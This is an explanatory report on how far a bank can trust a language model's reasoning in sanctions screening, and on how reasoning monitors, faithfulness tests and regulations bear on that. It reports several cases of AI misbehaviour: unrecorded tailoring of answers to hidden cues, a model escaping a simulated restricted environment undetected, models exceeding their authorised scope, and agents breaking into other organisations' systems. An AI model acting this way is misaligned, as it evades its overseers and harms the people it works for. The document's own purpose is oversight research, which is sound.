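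*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion study by Young, shows how much the method matters. It applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases classified 74.4% as faithful, and adding language-model judges to the search raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet, used to judge whether the hint mattered in the reasoning, classified 69.7% as faithful. For Qwen3.5-27B, the last two methods differed by 30.6 percentage points.

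Changing the classifier can even reverse the order of the hints. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the study that supplied the data, the Sonnet judge rated models least faithful about the professor's opinion, at 53.9%. By Young's word search, models mentioned that hint most often, omitting it in only 2.4% of cases. A model can write "the professor thinks C" without presenting it as a reason for choosing C. A bank that compares two models should therefore use the same classifier for both, and shouldn't compare its own result with a published percentage.

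Young counted a model as influenced by a hint whenever it gave the hinted wrong answer, but some models would have got the question wrong anyway. Li and colleagues also asked each question without a hint. Their model gave the hinted wrong answer 112 times when the hint was an appeal to authority, but in only 48 of those cases had it answered correctly without the hint.

### Hints that arrive through tools

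Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. The bank's model gets much of its information from tools, so a hint might also come from a customer file, such as an old email from a manager who wants this account opened. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hint's location makes a difference.

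The study tested 15 open-weight models on 5,000 prompts containing a cue to the user's preferences, plus 100 controls without one. One scenario concerns a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's outlook or raw material that implied it, such as emails or browsing history. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The main analysis kept only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

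Gema and colleagues set a higher bar than a mention. They counted reasoning as open only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the preference. If $F$ is the share of answers that followed the cue and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning stated the intention, then the share of all cases with unrecorded tailoring is

$$U=F(1-V).$$

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then $U=0.5\times0.4=0.2$.

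All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models weren't simply overlooking the cues, because the 11 that took a separate reading test each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time, and between 43% and 58% of answers followed it in every condition.

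Instructions helped only to a limited extent. A prompt telling the model to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models. For the Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded tailoring increased when the cue was in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

Gema and colleagues also used two other models as monitors. Access to the reasoning helped GPT-4o-mini in both settings, but gave the newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, a detectable advantage only when the cue was in the user's message.

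This is a reason for the bank to plant some of its test hints in tool results. The size of the effect may not carry over, because the scenarios were about topics such as politics and ethics, and the researchers wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model choose it. The choice of judge mattered here too, as a second judge reproduced the main findings but gave every model a higher rate of recorded decisions.

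### Editing the reasoning

A hint test shows what the model disclosed about one planted influence, but not whether the written reasoning affected the answer. To test this, in a 2023 study, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. Models could still reach correct answers after such disruption, which suggested that some of the text justified an answer the model would have given anyway.

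However, an unchanged answer is ambiguous. If the bank changes "no match" to "exact match" in the model's reasoning and the model still approves, the line may have had no effect on the answer. Or the model may have checked the line against the search result and corrected it, as a careful officer would.

The length of a model's reasoning after an edit gives some indication of whether the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that inserting random text or characters often lengthened the remaining reasoning by more than 50%, even when final accuracy held up. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to repair the damage. Paraphrasing, by contrast, shortened most models' reasoning by about 60%, and the models expressed less doubt and stopped too early.

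Experimenters who alter a reasoning step have to decide whether to let the model repair it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step in an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and lets the agent continue, so later steps can undo the change. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead describes corrupting a step and deleting everything after it. According to Young, that work found that steps lost influence beyond a point 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning. A closing line such as "all owners checked, no concerns" may therefore come after the model has made its decision.

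A change in the answer after the written reasoning is edited is also ambiguous, because any damage to the text might confuse the model. Two 2026 studies address this with edits that imply a particular new answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) counts a success only when the model changes to that answer, and applies a standard behavioural test to the same items for comparison. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies the idea to structured intermediate records, similar to the form a bank might require before a verdict. If the form is changed from "no match" to "exact match", the verdict should become "decline". A switch to "needs more information" would show only that the edit had some effect.

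The bank could run this test on a hosted model by splitting the job into two separate calls. The first fills in the form, and the second reads it and decides. If the second call sees nothing else about the applicant, the address can affect the verdict only through the form's entries. The bank would still have to test whether the address affected those entries.

An edit test could also mislead if the model recognises the tampering and behaves differently. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models detected edits with very modest accuracy, and were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. Ordinary variation between runs could also distort the result. If 12 verdicts in 100 change after an edit and four in 100 change without one, the edit accounts for only about eight percentage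 points. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filter that makes such estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by noise.

### Reading and altering activations

With open weights, researchers can look for the decision inside the network using a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to predict something, such as which answer the model will give. Young cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) in which probes indicated that models often settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning that no longer affected it.

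A successful probe shows that information is present, but the model may not be using it. Testing for use means changing the activations. Researchers can remove a component (ablation) or copy activations from one run into another (patching). *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) uses patching to measure how much an answer $y$ depends on the activations at the positions of the reasoning text. It compares a run with written reasoning, $x_c$, with one without it, $x_{\neg c}$, and copies the activations from the second into the first:

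$$\Delta=\max\big(0,\ \log P(y\mid x_c)-\log P(y\mid \text{patch}(x_c,x_{\neg c}))\big).$$

If patching lowers the probability of "approve" from 90% to 30%, $\Delta$ is $\ln(0.9/0.3)\approx1.1$. Any large disturbance might lower the probability somewhat, so the method also patches the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the reasoning, as a placebo. If the placebo lowers the probability only to 85%, its $\Delta$ is about 0.06, and the answer seems to depend on the reasoning. If the two drops are similar, the model may have bypassed its written reasoning.

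### Four properties that can come apart

Li and colleagues argue that people often treat evidence about one aspect of a model's reasoning as evidence about another. They separate four properties, each with its own test:

| Property | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer see any of the reasoning? | The text or a version of it is available |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the internal computation? | Activations encode what a step says and help to cause the output |
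| Mechanistic localisability | Can researchers isolate a compact mechanism? | Intervening on it changes the behaviour predictably |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the property of interest? | The monitor beats a simple baseline on unseen cases |

Localisability is a stricter condition than having an internal cause, because a real computation may be spread across the whole network. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. A sanctions specialist might see a mistake in a faithful trace that a junior clerk would miss.

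Their two case studies use open-weight models. In one, the monitor failed even though there was internal evidence of the reasoning. In the other, the monitor succeeded, but the researchers couldn't locate the mechanism.

#### Security flaws and a jury that knew the answer

The security study used 200 tasks in which DeepSeek-14B had to decide whether code contained a vulnerability, what type it was, and whether an attacker could exploit it. Li and colleagues fed the model its own earlier text and trained probes on its activations to detect whether the text identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed exploitability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

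The probe results are weaker evidence than they seem. A classifier given only the words did about as well, and the probes' advantage over it was no greater when the model read its own analysis than when it read another model's. The probes may therefore have detected only what the model was reading. Also, for 170 of the 200 outputs, the text was the explanation that followed the reasoning block, not the reasoning itself.

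The researchers therefore intervened on the direction in the activations that the probe associated with identifying a vulnerability, replacing each activation's component along it with an average value. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. It also removed the statement identifying a vulnerability in 13 of the 27 cases that had contained one. The p-values were 0.051 and 0.034, without correction for multiple tests, and the team could compare verdicts in only 36 of the 59 pairs. The results are some, but not strong, causal evidence that the stated step mattered.

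The monitor, a jury of three OpenAI models, received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and classified each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Li and colleagues compared its labels with human labels and with a rule that always answers "correct".

| Model that wrote the analysis | Jury accuracy | Always "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 0.42 | 0.53 |
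| QwQ-32B | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The jury labelled only four of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and called most of the others partially correct. In one incorrect analysis, which the jury accepted as correct, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters embedded in a string would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of it. The explanation was coherent but wrong, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. The jury called almost nothing correct under a stricter rubric that required quotations from the code.

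Lack of information can't explain this failure. An independent expert given the same material agreed moderately with the original human labels (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement), while the jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15.

This result doesn't show that juries can't judge security reasoning. The jury would probably do better on ordinary cases, because the test set deliberately contained an unusually large share of the monitor's errors. With only two categories, correct and not correct, the jury scored above the baseline for all three models, but not significantly. In exploratory tests on two models, a jury drawn from three developers did beat the two-category baseline, although its Gemini member often failed to return a usable vote.

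The main lesson for the bank is to find out why a monitor misses bad decisions on near matches before making the model write longer explanations. Longer explanations won't help if the monitor already has the necessary facts but can't evaluate them.

#### An expert's opinion and seven searches for its effect

The other study asked DeepSeek-14B 398 factual questions in four versions: a plain one, one saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer, one presenting the same answer as the user's own belief, and one moving a wrong answer to position (A). The expert endorsement had the largest effect. Asked about Pope Urban II's discussion of Jerusalem, the model correctly chose pilgrimages, but it switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. It did not switch when the prompt presented the same answer as the user's view.

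GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, correctly sorted all 22 cases in a balanced test into changed and unchanged answers. But it also had the correct answers. Every changed case ended in the hinted answer and every control in the correct one, so a rule that ignored the reasoning and only checked whether the final answer was correct would also have scored 22 out of 22. A bank deciding on a new applicant has no correct answer to check against, so this test is little guide to how well a monitor would do from the reasoning alone.

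Li and colleagues then tried to find where in the network the expert's opinion took effect. They copied activations from the plain run into the hinted run and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer:

$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{hinted}}}.$$

Here the margin $m$ is the model's internal score for the correct answer minus its score for the hinted answer. If $m$ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the hinted run and 1 after patching, $R$ is 0.5, so the patch restored half of the lost margin. A patch at the right place should restore more of the margin when the hint changed the answer than in matched controls.

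Seven such analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism. A scan over layers and token positions found some promising sites, but their apparent advantage disappeared when the researchers patched them jointly or tested them on other cases. Susceptibility to authority may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too imprecise to find its source. The measure also has limits, because $R$ is cut off at 0 and 1 and its denominator varies from case to case.

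The written reasoning mentioned the expert in 73% of the selected traces, but these mentions had no clear relation to how much patching restored. Li and colleagues conclude that the traces' faithfulness remains unverified, not that the traces were unfaithful. They propose a reporting standard that would distinguish these claims.

They expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to be better monitors, which would raise monitorability without establishing faithfulness. Once a monitor outperforms people, agreement with human labels is no longer a sufficient test of it, and researchers need another check, such as running the alleged exploit. The bank can check exact matches by looking them up, but it has no similar check for judgements on which its own officers disagree.

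### How much models can do without writing

A model can also reach an answer with no written reasoning. Researchers measure this ability by how hard a problem the model can solve this way, with difficulty expressed as the time a person would need. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated that GPT-5.5 gets half the questions right when they would take a person roughly three minutes, and found that this length had doubled about every year since 2019.

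GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, appears to be far ahead of that trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reports the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition-level mathematics student about 40 minutes. No model that AISI had tested before got beyond about six minutes. AISI's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

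At one doubling a year, going from six minutes to 40 would take nearly three years. The times are estimates of difficulty, and the two groups used different problems, so AISI's 40 minutes and Ward and colleagues' three minutes shouldn't be plotted as one trend. They also describe what a model can do when it has to work without writing out its reasoning, which may differ from what it does when it is free to write.

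OpenAI investigated the causes in its November study of monitorability. Lower perplexity in the base model, the model before any further training, improved reasoning without written text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers have always tried to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress makes models better at silent reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better silent reasoning, and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done.

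OpenAI's researchers also found that some changes to a model's architecture improved silent reasoning. They treat a model's ability to reason silently and its control over what its written reasoning contains as imperfect proxies for monitorability. They take both as evidence that models will become harder to monitor through written reasoning as they become more capable.

#### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

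Astra's architecture had already caused a dispute. Just before the model's release, the technology publication The Information reported that part of it used "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer. Such a network passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, which lets it do more computation between one written word and the next. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that looping also saves computing power.

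Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra's reasoning than about the precedent, because competitors might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and some of his colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping so that the reasoning stayed legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder anyway, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

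OpenAI's November study lends some support to both sides, since perplexity matters even when the architecture stays the same, and some architectural changes matter too. It is harder to say how much of Astra's 40 minutes comes from looping. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the 2025 position paper that recommended that developers evaluate and report this property.

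None of this means that Astra behaves worse. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra did so in none. A bank using a model like Astra may well get better decisions but less evidence of how the model reached them.

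#### Monitoring actions alone

If the written reasoning becomes less informative, monitors can still use the record of the model's actions. AISI also tested a monitor that was given only a model's actions, not its reasoning, while the model tried to leave a simulated restricted environment. In the least protected environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The model refused to take part in 64% of runs, so it succeeded undetected in roughly 16% of all runs. The tested model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions.

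The bank's task is easier than AISI's because its program only has to check for a sanctions search on every owner, while AISI's monitor had to recognise misconduct without a specification of what form it would take. AISI's result is a reason for caution about using an action monitor for anything the procedure doesn't spell out.

### When the reasoning has to pass through the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* offers a good reply to much of this pessimism. It argues that a long chain of dependent steps needs working memory, somewhere to keep intermediate results for later use. A single pass through a standard transformer has too few layers to hold a sufficiently long chain, so the chain has to pass through the written text. When a task is hard enough, the text is therefore part of the computation, and a monitor that reads it sees steps the model needed. Li and colleagues credit Scott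 Emmons and colleagues (2025) with a similar distinction between reasoning that computes an answer and reasoning that rationalises one.

The evidence on the length of reasoning fits this argument. In an earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The researchers also found that a customer running a large model at low reasoning effort could get the same performance and more monitorable reasoning from a smaller model at higher effort, though this would take more computing power.

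The argument covers only tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and that set shrinks as models improve through looping or lower perplexity. It also establishes only that the necessary intermediate results are somewhere in the text. A reader may not understand them, and the text may not mention an influence, such as an address, that the model could apply without intermediate steps.

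Most of the bank's decisions are quick enough that a model may not need to write anything down to make them. An officer who has the register, ownership and sanctions results for Larkfield Joinery can reach a verdict in seconds, and comparing Susan Clark's birth date with Susan Clarke's takes perhaps a minute. Both are well within the three minutes that Ward and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5, although they used a different kind of question. The same is probably true of much routine organisational work, such as sorting claims, checking an invoice against an order or deciding whether a complaint needs a manager.

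Some of the bank's work does have to leave a record. A model can't know from its training what today's sanctions list contains, so however capable it is, it can't replace the search with unwritten reasoning. It has to query the list through a tool, and the query is logged. Tracing a company through six layers of trusts and holding companies also takes a series of queries, each depending on the previous result. The necessity argument is stronger for these steps than for written reasoning, because the missing information is outside the model.

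The bank can estimate which types of case need written reasoning by running several hundred past applications with reasoning on and again with it off, where the provider allows that, and comparing the verdicts. If accuracy on near matches hardly changes, the model didn't need the written reasoning for them, so the bank can't trust that reasoning on the grounds that it was necessary. If accuracy falls sharply on cases with complicated ownership, the written reasoning contributed to the verdicts there.

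For near matches, that leaves tests that don't depend on the text. The bank can resubmit Susan Clark's application with the listed woman's birth date, and again with her own birth date but an address in a poorer area. If the written reasoning reflects how the model decides, the first change should stop the approval and the second should make no difference.

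## Audit practice and rules for vetting a model's reasoning

Resubmitting Susan Clark's application with a different birth date tests the model on one nearly identical application. The bank is responsible for thousands of applications, so it also needs to know how many of these tests to run, what it can conclude from them and what a regulator may ask to see. It might hope the model's developer has already done some of this work.

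### What developers disclose

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose facts that developers should publish so that outsiders can track whether written reasoning is still useful for monitoring. They collected 21 candidate indicators and scored each from 1 to 5 on five questions: how informative it is, whether a method for measuring it exists, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely a developer is to agree. They then chose an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on.

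| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning and needs to | Outside access to the raw reasoning and to details of the architecture |
| People can read it | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the computation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitor |
| Reading the reasoning helps the monitor | The monitor's results with the reasoning and with actions alone |

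The scores are rough, since one researcher assigned them, another reviewed them, and only 1 and 5 had definitions. Details of the architecture scored lower than access to the reasoning, but Davies and Bearman included both because a model can keep writing out its reasoning while doing more of it outside the written text.

Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by mid-October 2026. All three developers fully reported the last indicator, uplift, and partly reported the other four. "Partly" usually means that the developer tested only one domain or method, put the result in a research paper rather than the model's system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible, since at least one developer has reported each indicator. This conclusion is generous, because no developer fully reported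 four of the five.

The published results are also hard to compare because each developer uses its own definitions and tests. Some of this difficulty would remain under Davies and Bearman's proposal, which avoids prescribing particular tests, partly to make the indicators harder to game. Disclosure also does not guarantee that a developer will act on bad results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that it showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

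### What a customer still cannot check

Even a full set of indicators would describe only the developer's model in the developer's tests. Davies and Bearman want faithfulness scores from before and after the developer's later training, but customers fine-tune the model after that. The detection tests look for behaviour such as sabotage, and forgetting a sanctions search isn't sabotage. The bank would also use its own monitor, which may be better or worse than the developer's.

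The bank probably wouldn't get the raw reasoning either. Davies and Bearman recommend access for developers' in-house evaluators, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. There is some precedent in a pilot where developers gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, their internal models' raw chains of thought under agreed terms. But METR was assessing the developers' models, not a customer's version of one.

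A bank that customises a closed model therefore can't establish whether the summaries leave out an admission that the model skipped a check, or whether fine-tuning has made the reasoning less faithful. It can still measure uplift. It could take 200 near matches whose right answers it knows, and give officers the log alone for a random half and the log with the summary for the rest. If the officers catch no more of the model's mistakes with the summary, the bank has little reason to rely on summaries for that purpose.

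### A licensing statement for the bank's check

The bank now has several kinds of evidence, each supporting a different claim. To keep them apart, Li and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning should attach a "licensing statement". "Licensing" here refers to the conclusions the evidence supports, not to legal permission. The statement lists the property claimed, the cases it covers, the tier of access, the material examined, the method and the baseline, and marks each link between the model and the monitor as supported, unsupported or assumed.

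A conclusion is licensed if tests support every link it needs. It is not licensed if any of those links is unsupported, which includes links for which the tests were inconclusive. If no link is unsupported but at least one is only assumed, the conclusion is conditionally licensed, and the statement should explain how someone could test the assumption.

Li and colleagues' chain runs from the model to its reasoning, its output and the monitor, and they note that for an agent it extends to actions. The bank needs that extension because the log is its best evidence. Suppose it uses a hosted model that provides summaries (Tier III), and its tests gave these invented results:

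| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Run to log | The bank's software made 50 test calls, and all appeared in the log | Supported |
| Log to checking program | Staff deleted one search from each of 300 logs, and the program flagged them all | Supported |
| Search result to verdict | The model declined all 300 companies with a planted exact match | Supported |
| Model to summary | Changing only the address changed 10 of 200 near-match verdicts, and the summaries mentioned it in two | Unsupported |
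| Summary to officer | Nobody has compared officers' results with and without the summary | Assumed |

The bank may then conclude that its program can detect whether a sanctions search ran, and that an exact match leads this version of the model to decline companies like those tested. It may give officers the summaries to help them find bad decisions only if the experiment with 200 near matches shows that the summaries do help. It may not present a summary to a regulator as the reason the model approved Susan Clark.

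The template doesn't specify how much evidence a link needs to count as "supported". In their worked example, Li and colleagues mark a monitor as supported because it was right in all 22 cases. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 84.6% to 100%. If the bank's model handled 22 out of 22 exact matches correctly, the bank still couldn't rule out that the model approves 15% of listed owners, so the bank has to set its own standard of evidence.

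### What US bank regulators ask for

From 2011, American banks vetted their models under guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Two other regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, issued the same text.

Much of it would suit the bank's problem. It describes validation as assessing a model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and continuing to monitor it. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get changes made. It applies the same principles to products from outside suppliers, even though the bank may never see the code or data.

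However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or financial theory behind it. The first exclusion covers the bank's language model, and the second covers the gate that blocks premature approvals. The revision also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering compliance, the area closest to the bank's sanctions check. The Federal Reserve expects a bank's own governance to cover whatever the guidance leaves out.

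Even for models within its scope, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

The OCC announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. An opinion article in American Banker supports dropping a framework that didn't fit but says the real risk is the lack of a replacement, since examiners will still ask how a bank tests such systems and who challenges the results. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had already begun discussing AI in every routine examination, including its use in customer verification and sanctions screening, but had not required particular practices.

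The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework dated 4 November, gives examiners more direction on AI. Its title is a new name for AI that follows an executive order. The OCC suggests that banks match their controls to the consequences of a failure rather than to how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, a model that opens accounts needs more testing than the same model writing notes for an officer who decides whether to open them.

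Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the framework creates no requirements for banks but indicates what examiners may look for. Before deploying a system and after any material change, a bank may document the system's purpose, which data and tools it can use, what actions it can take and when a person must review them. The bank's existing legal duties stay the same, so a missed sanctions match is equally serious whether a model or an officer missed it.

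### Clinicians, the EU and the limits of an explanation

Since 2016, American law has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices. One condition is that the clinician can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA may regulate software that doesn't meet this condition as a device, but failing to meet it doesn't make the software illegal.

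The test concerns what the clinician can check, not how the software reached its recommendation. If a program shows the relevant guideline and the patient's results, a clinician can judge whether the recommendation follows from them, even if the network reached it some other way. The bank could do the same for near matches by giving an officer both names, both birth dates and the entry on the sanctions list. The officer could then decide without trusting the model's explanation of its reasoning, although this saves less labour and works only if the officer actually checks the details.

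The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets several requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires them to be able to log events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can override the system and are aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, covering the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

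The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing an individual's creditworthiness but not opening an account for a company, so the Larkfield check probably falls outside these articles. If the bank used the same model to assess people for personal loans, that use would be covered. The original timetable applied the duties to listed uses from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months, so a bank has to confirm which date applies.

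These texts call for a bank or hospital to document a decision, explain it, or both. None requires proof that the explanation gives the actual basis for the model's decision.

| Task | Where it appears | What it would take for Susan Clark's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Document | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26; US bank guidance, as good practice | A log with the search, the near match, the verdict and the model version |
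| Explain | AI Act, Article 86; the FDA's test, in the form of a basis the clinician can review | A statement that the birth dates differ, with both dates |
| Prove | None of these texts | Tests showing that the birth date changes the verdict and the address doesn't |

A bank that wants proof has to seek it early and on its own initiative, because it can't rerun the case once the developer has retired the model. It should save the prompt, the model version and the sanctions entries the search returned that day. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points to a similar omission in US state laws, which require AI developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep.

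### Accountability when nobody can read the reasoning

In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. They begin with incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

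If the bank's model approves someone on a sanctions list, it may have misread the search result, which might be the developer's fault. It may have accepted a false statement in the applicant's file, which might involve fraud by the applicant. Or it may have treated a real match as a coincidence, perhaps because of a badly written instruction. Unless someone can read the model's reasoning, the bank may not be able to tell which of these happened or what to fix.

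One reply is that the bank is accountable whatever went on inside the model. Civil liability under US sanctions law, for example, generally doesn't depend on whether the bank knew it was dealing with a listed person. Nobody can read a compliance officer's mind either, and banks hold officers to account through rules, files and supervision. The bank can also test a model in a way it can't test an officer, by giving it the same case a hundred times with one fact changed, because the model won't remember the earlier attempts.

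This reply works well where the bank can say in advance what the model must do. It is much weaker for an agent that invents its own way of causing harm, because nobody has written a test for that. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI thinks its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the Hugging Face activity if it had been running. Readable reasoning would have been valuable there, and the failure was that nobody was monitoring it. Tests and logs can do most of the checking for the bank's four steps. O'Keefe and Winter's argument would be stronger if the bank gave the same model wider powers, such as writing to customers or moving money between accounts.

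### Cases for the bank's vetting plan

The bank should begin by listing the ways an application can go. A simplified version of its procedure has six branches:

| Branch | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The company is not active | Decline |
| Every owner's search is clear | Approve |
| An owner is an exact match | Decline |
| An owner is a near match but a different person | Approve |
| An owner is a near match and the same person | Decline |
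| Evidence is missing | Pass to a human |

Each branch needs its own test cases, and the bank will have to make up most of them because real listed owners are rare. The invented companies should vary as much as real ones in size, trade and ownership. For the last branch, testers can make the search tool time out, blank out an ownership record or supply a year-old sanctions list. The most revealing test is a failed search that returns an empty reply, since a model could easily mistake that for "no match". In the state machine experiments, prompting alone did worse on cases like these.

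The bank should also build pairs of applications that differ in one detail. The verdict should change when that detail is relevant, such as an owner's birth date or whether their share is above the ownership threshold. It should stay the same when the only difference is the address, the order of the owners or the style of the company's name.

A few verdicts may change by chance, so the direction of the changes matters. In the licensing statement above, 10 of 200 pairs got different verdicts when only the address changed. Suppose that in nine of them the model approved the applicant with the prosperous address and declined the other, and in one it did the reverse. If the address had no effect, each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The bank should treat such a split as evidence of bias. A five-to-five split would suggest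 a different fault, ordinary instability.

A program can check every log for the prescribed searches, both in testing and after launch, so the bank doesn't need to estimate from a sample how often the live model skips a search. But it needs to confirm that the program checks every case. Davies and Bearman mention an exercise in which testers attacked monitoring systems and found gaps in their coverage. The bank can look for such gaps by comparing the number of accounts opened each day with the number of logs checked. Officers can then spend their time on near matches and other judgements that a program can't assess.

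### How many runs are enough

Suppose the model fails on a fraction $p$ of the cases in a branch. The chance that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean test, with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean runs, the bank can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. After 30, it can only be that confident that the rate is below about 10%, and it would need 3,000 to lower the limit to 0.1%.

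These figures apply only to the kinds of case in the sample. A random sample of 300 applications may well include no listed owner, and a clean result would then be no evidence that the model declines them. Supporting the 1% figure in all six branches takes 300 runs in each, or 1,800 in total.

If each of the six bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 30%. To be 95% confident in all six at once, the bank should replace $3/n$ with $\ln(6/0.05)/n\approx4.8/n$, which means about 480 runs per branch.

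One failure in $n$ runs gives an upper bound of about $4.7/n$ on the failure rate, and two give about $6.3/n$. A bank that wants to support a limit of 1% and will accept one failure therefore needs about 475 runs. It must fix that number beforehand, because if it keeps adding runs until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. A bank that insists on no failures may reject a good model. A model that fails 0.5% of the time, within the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure.

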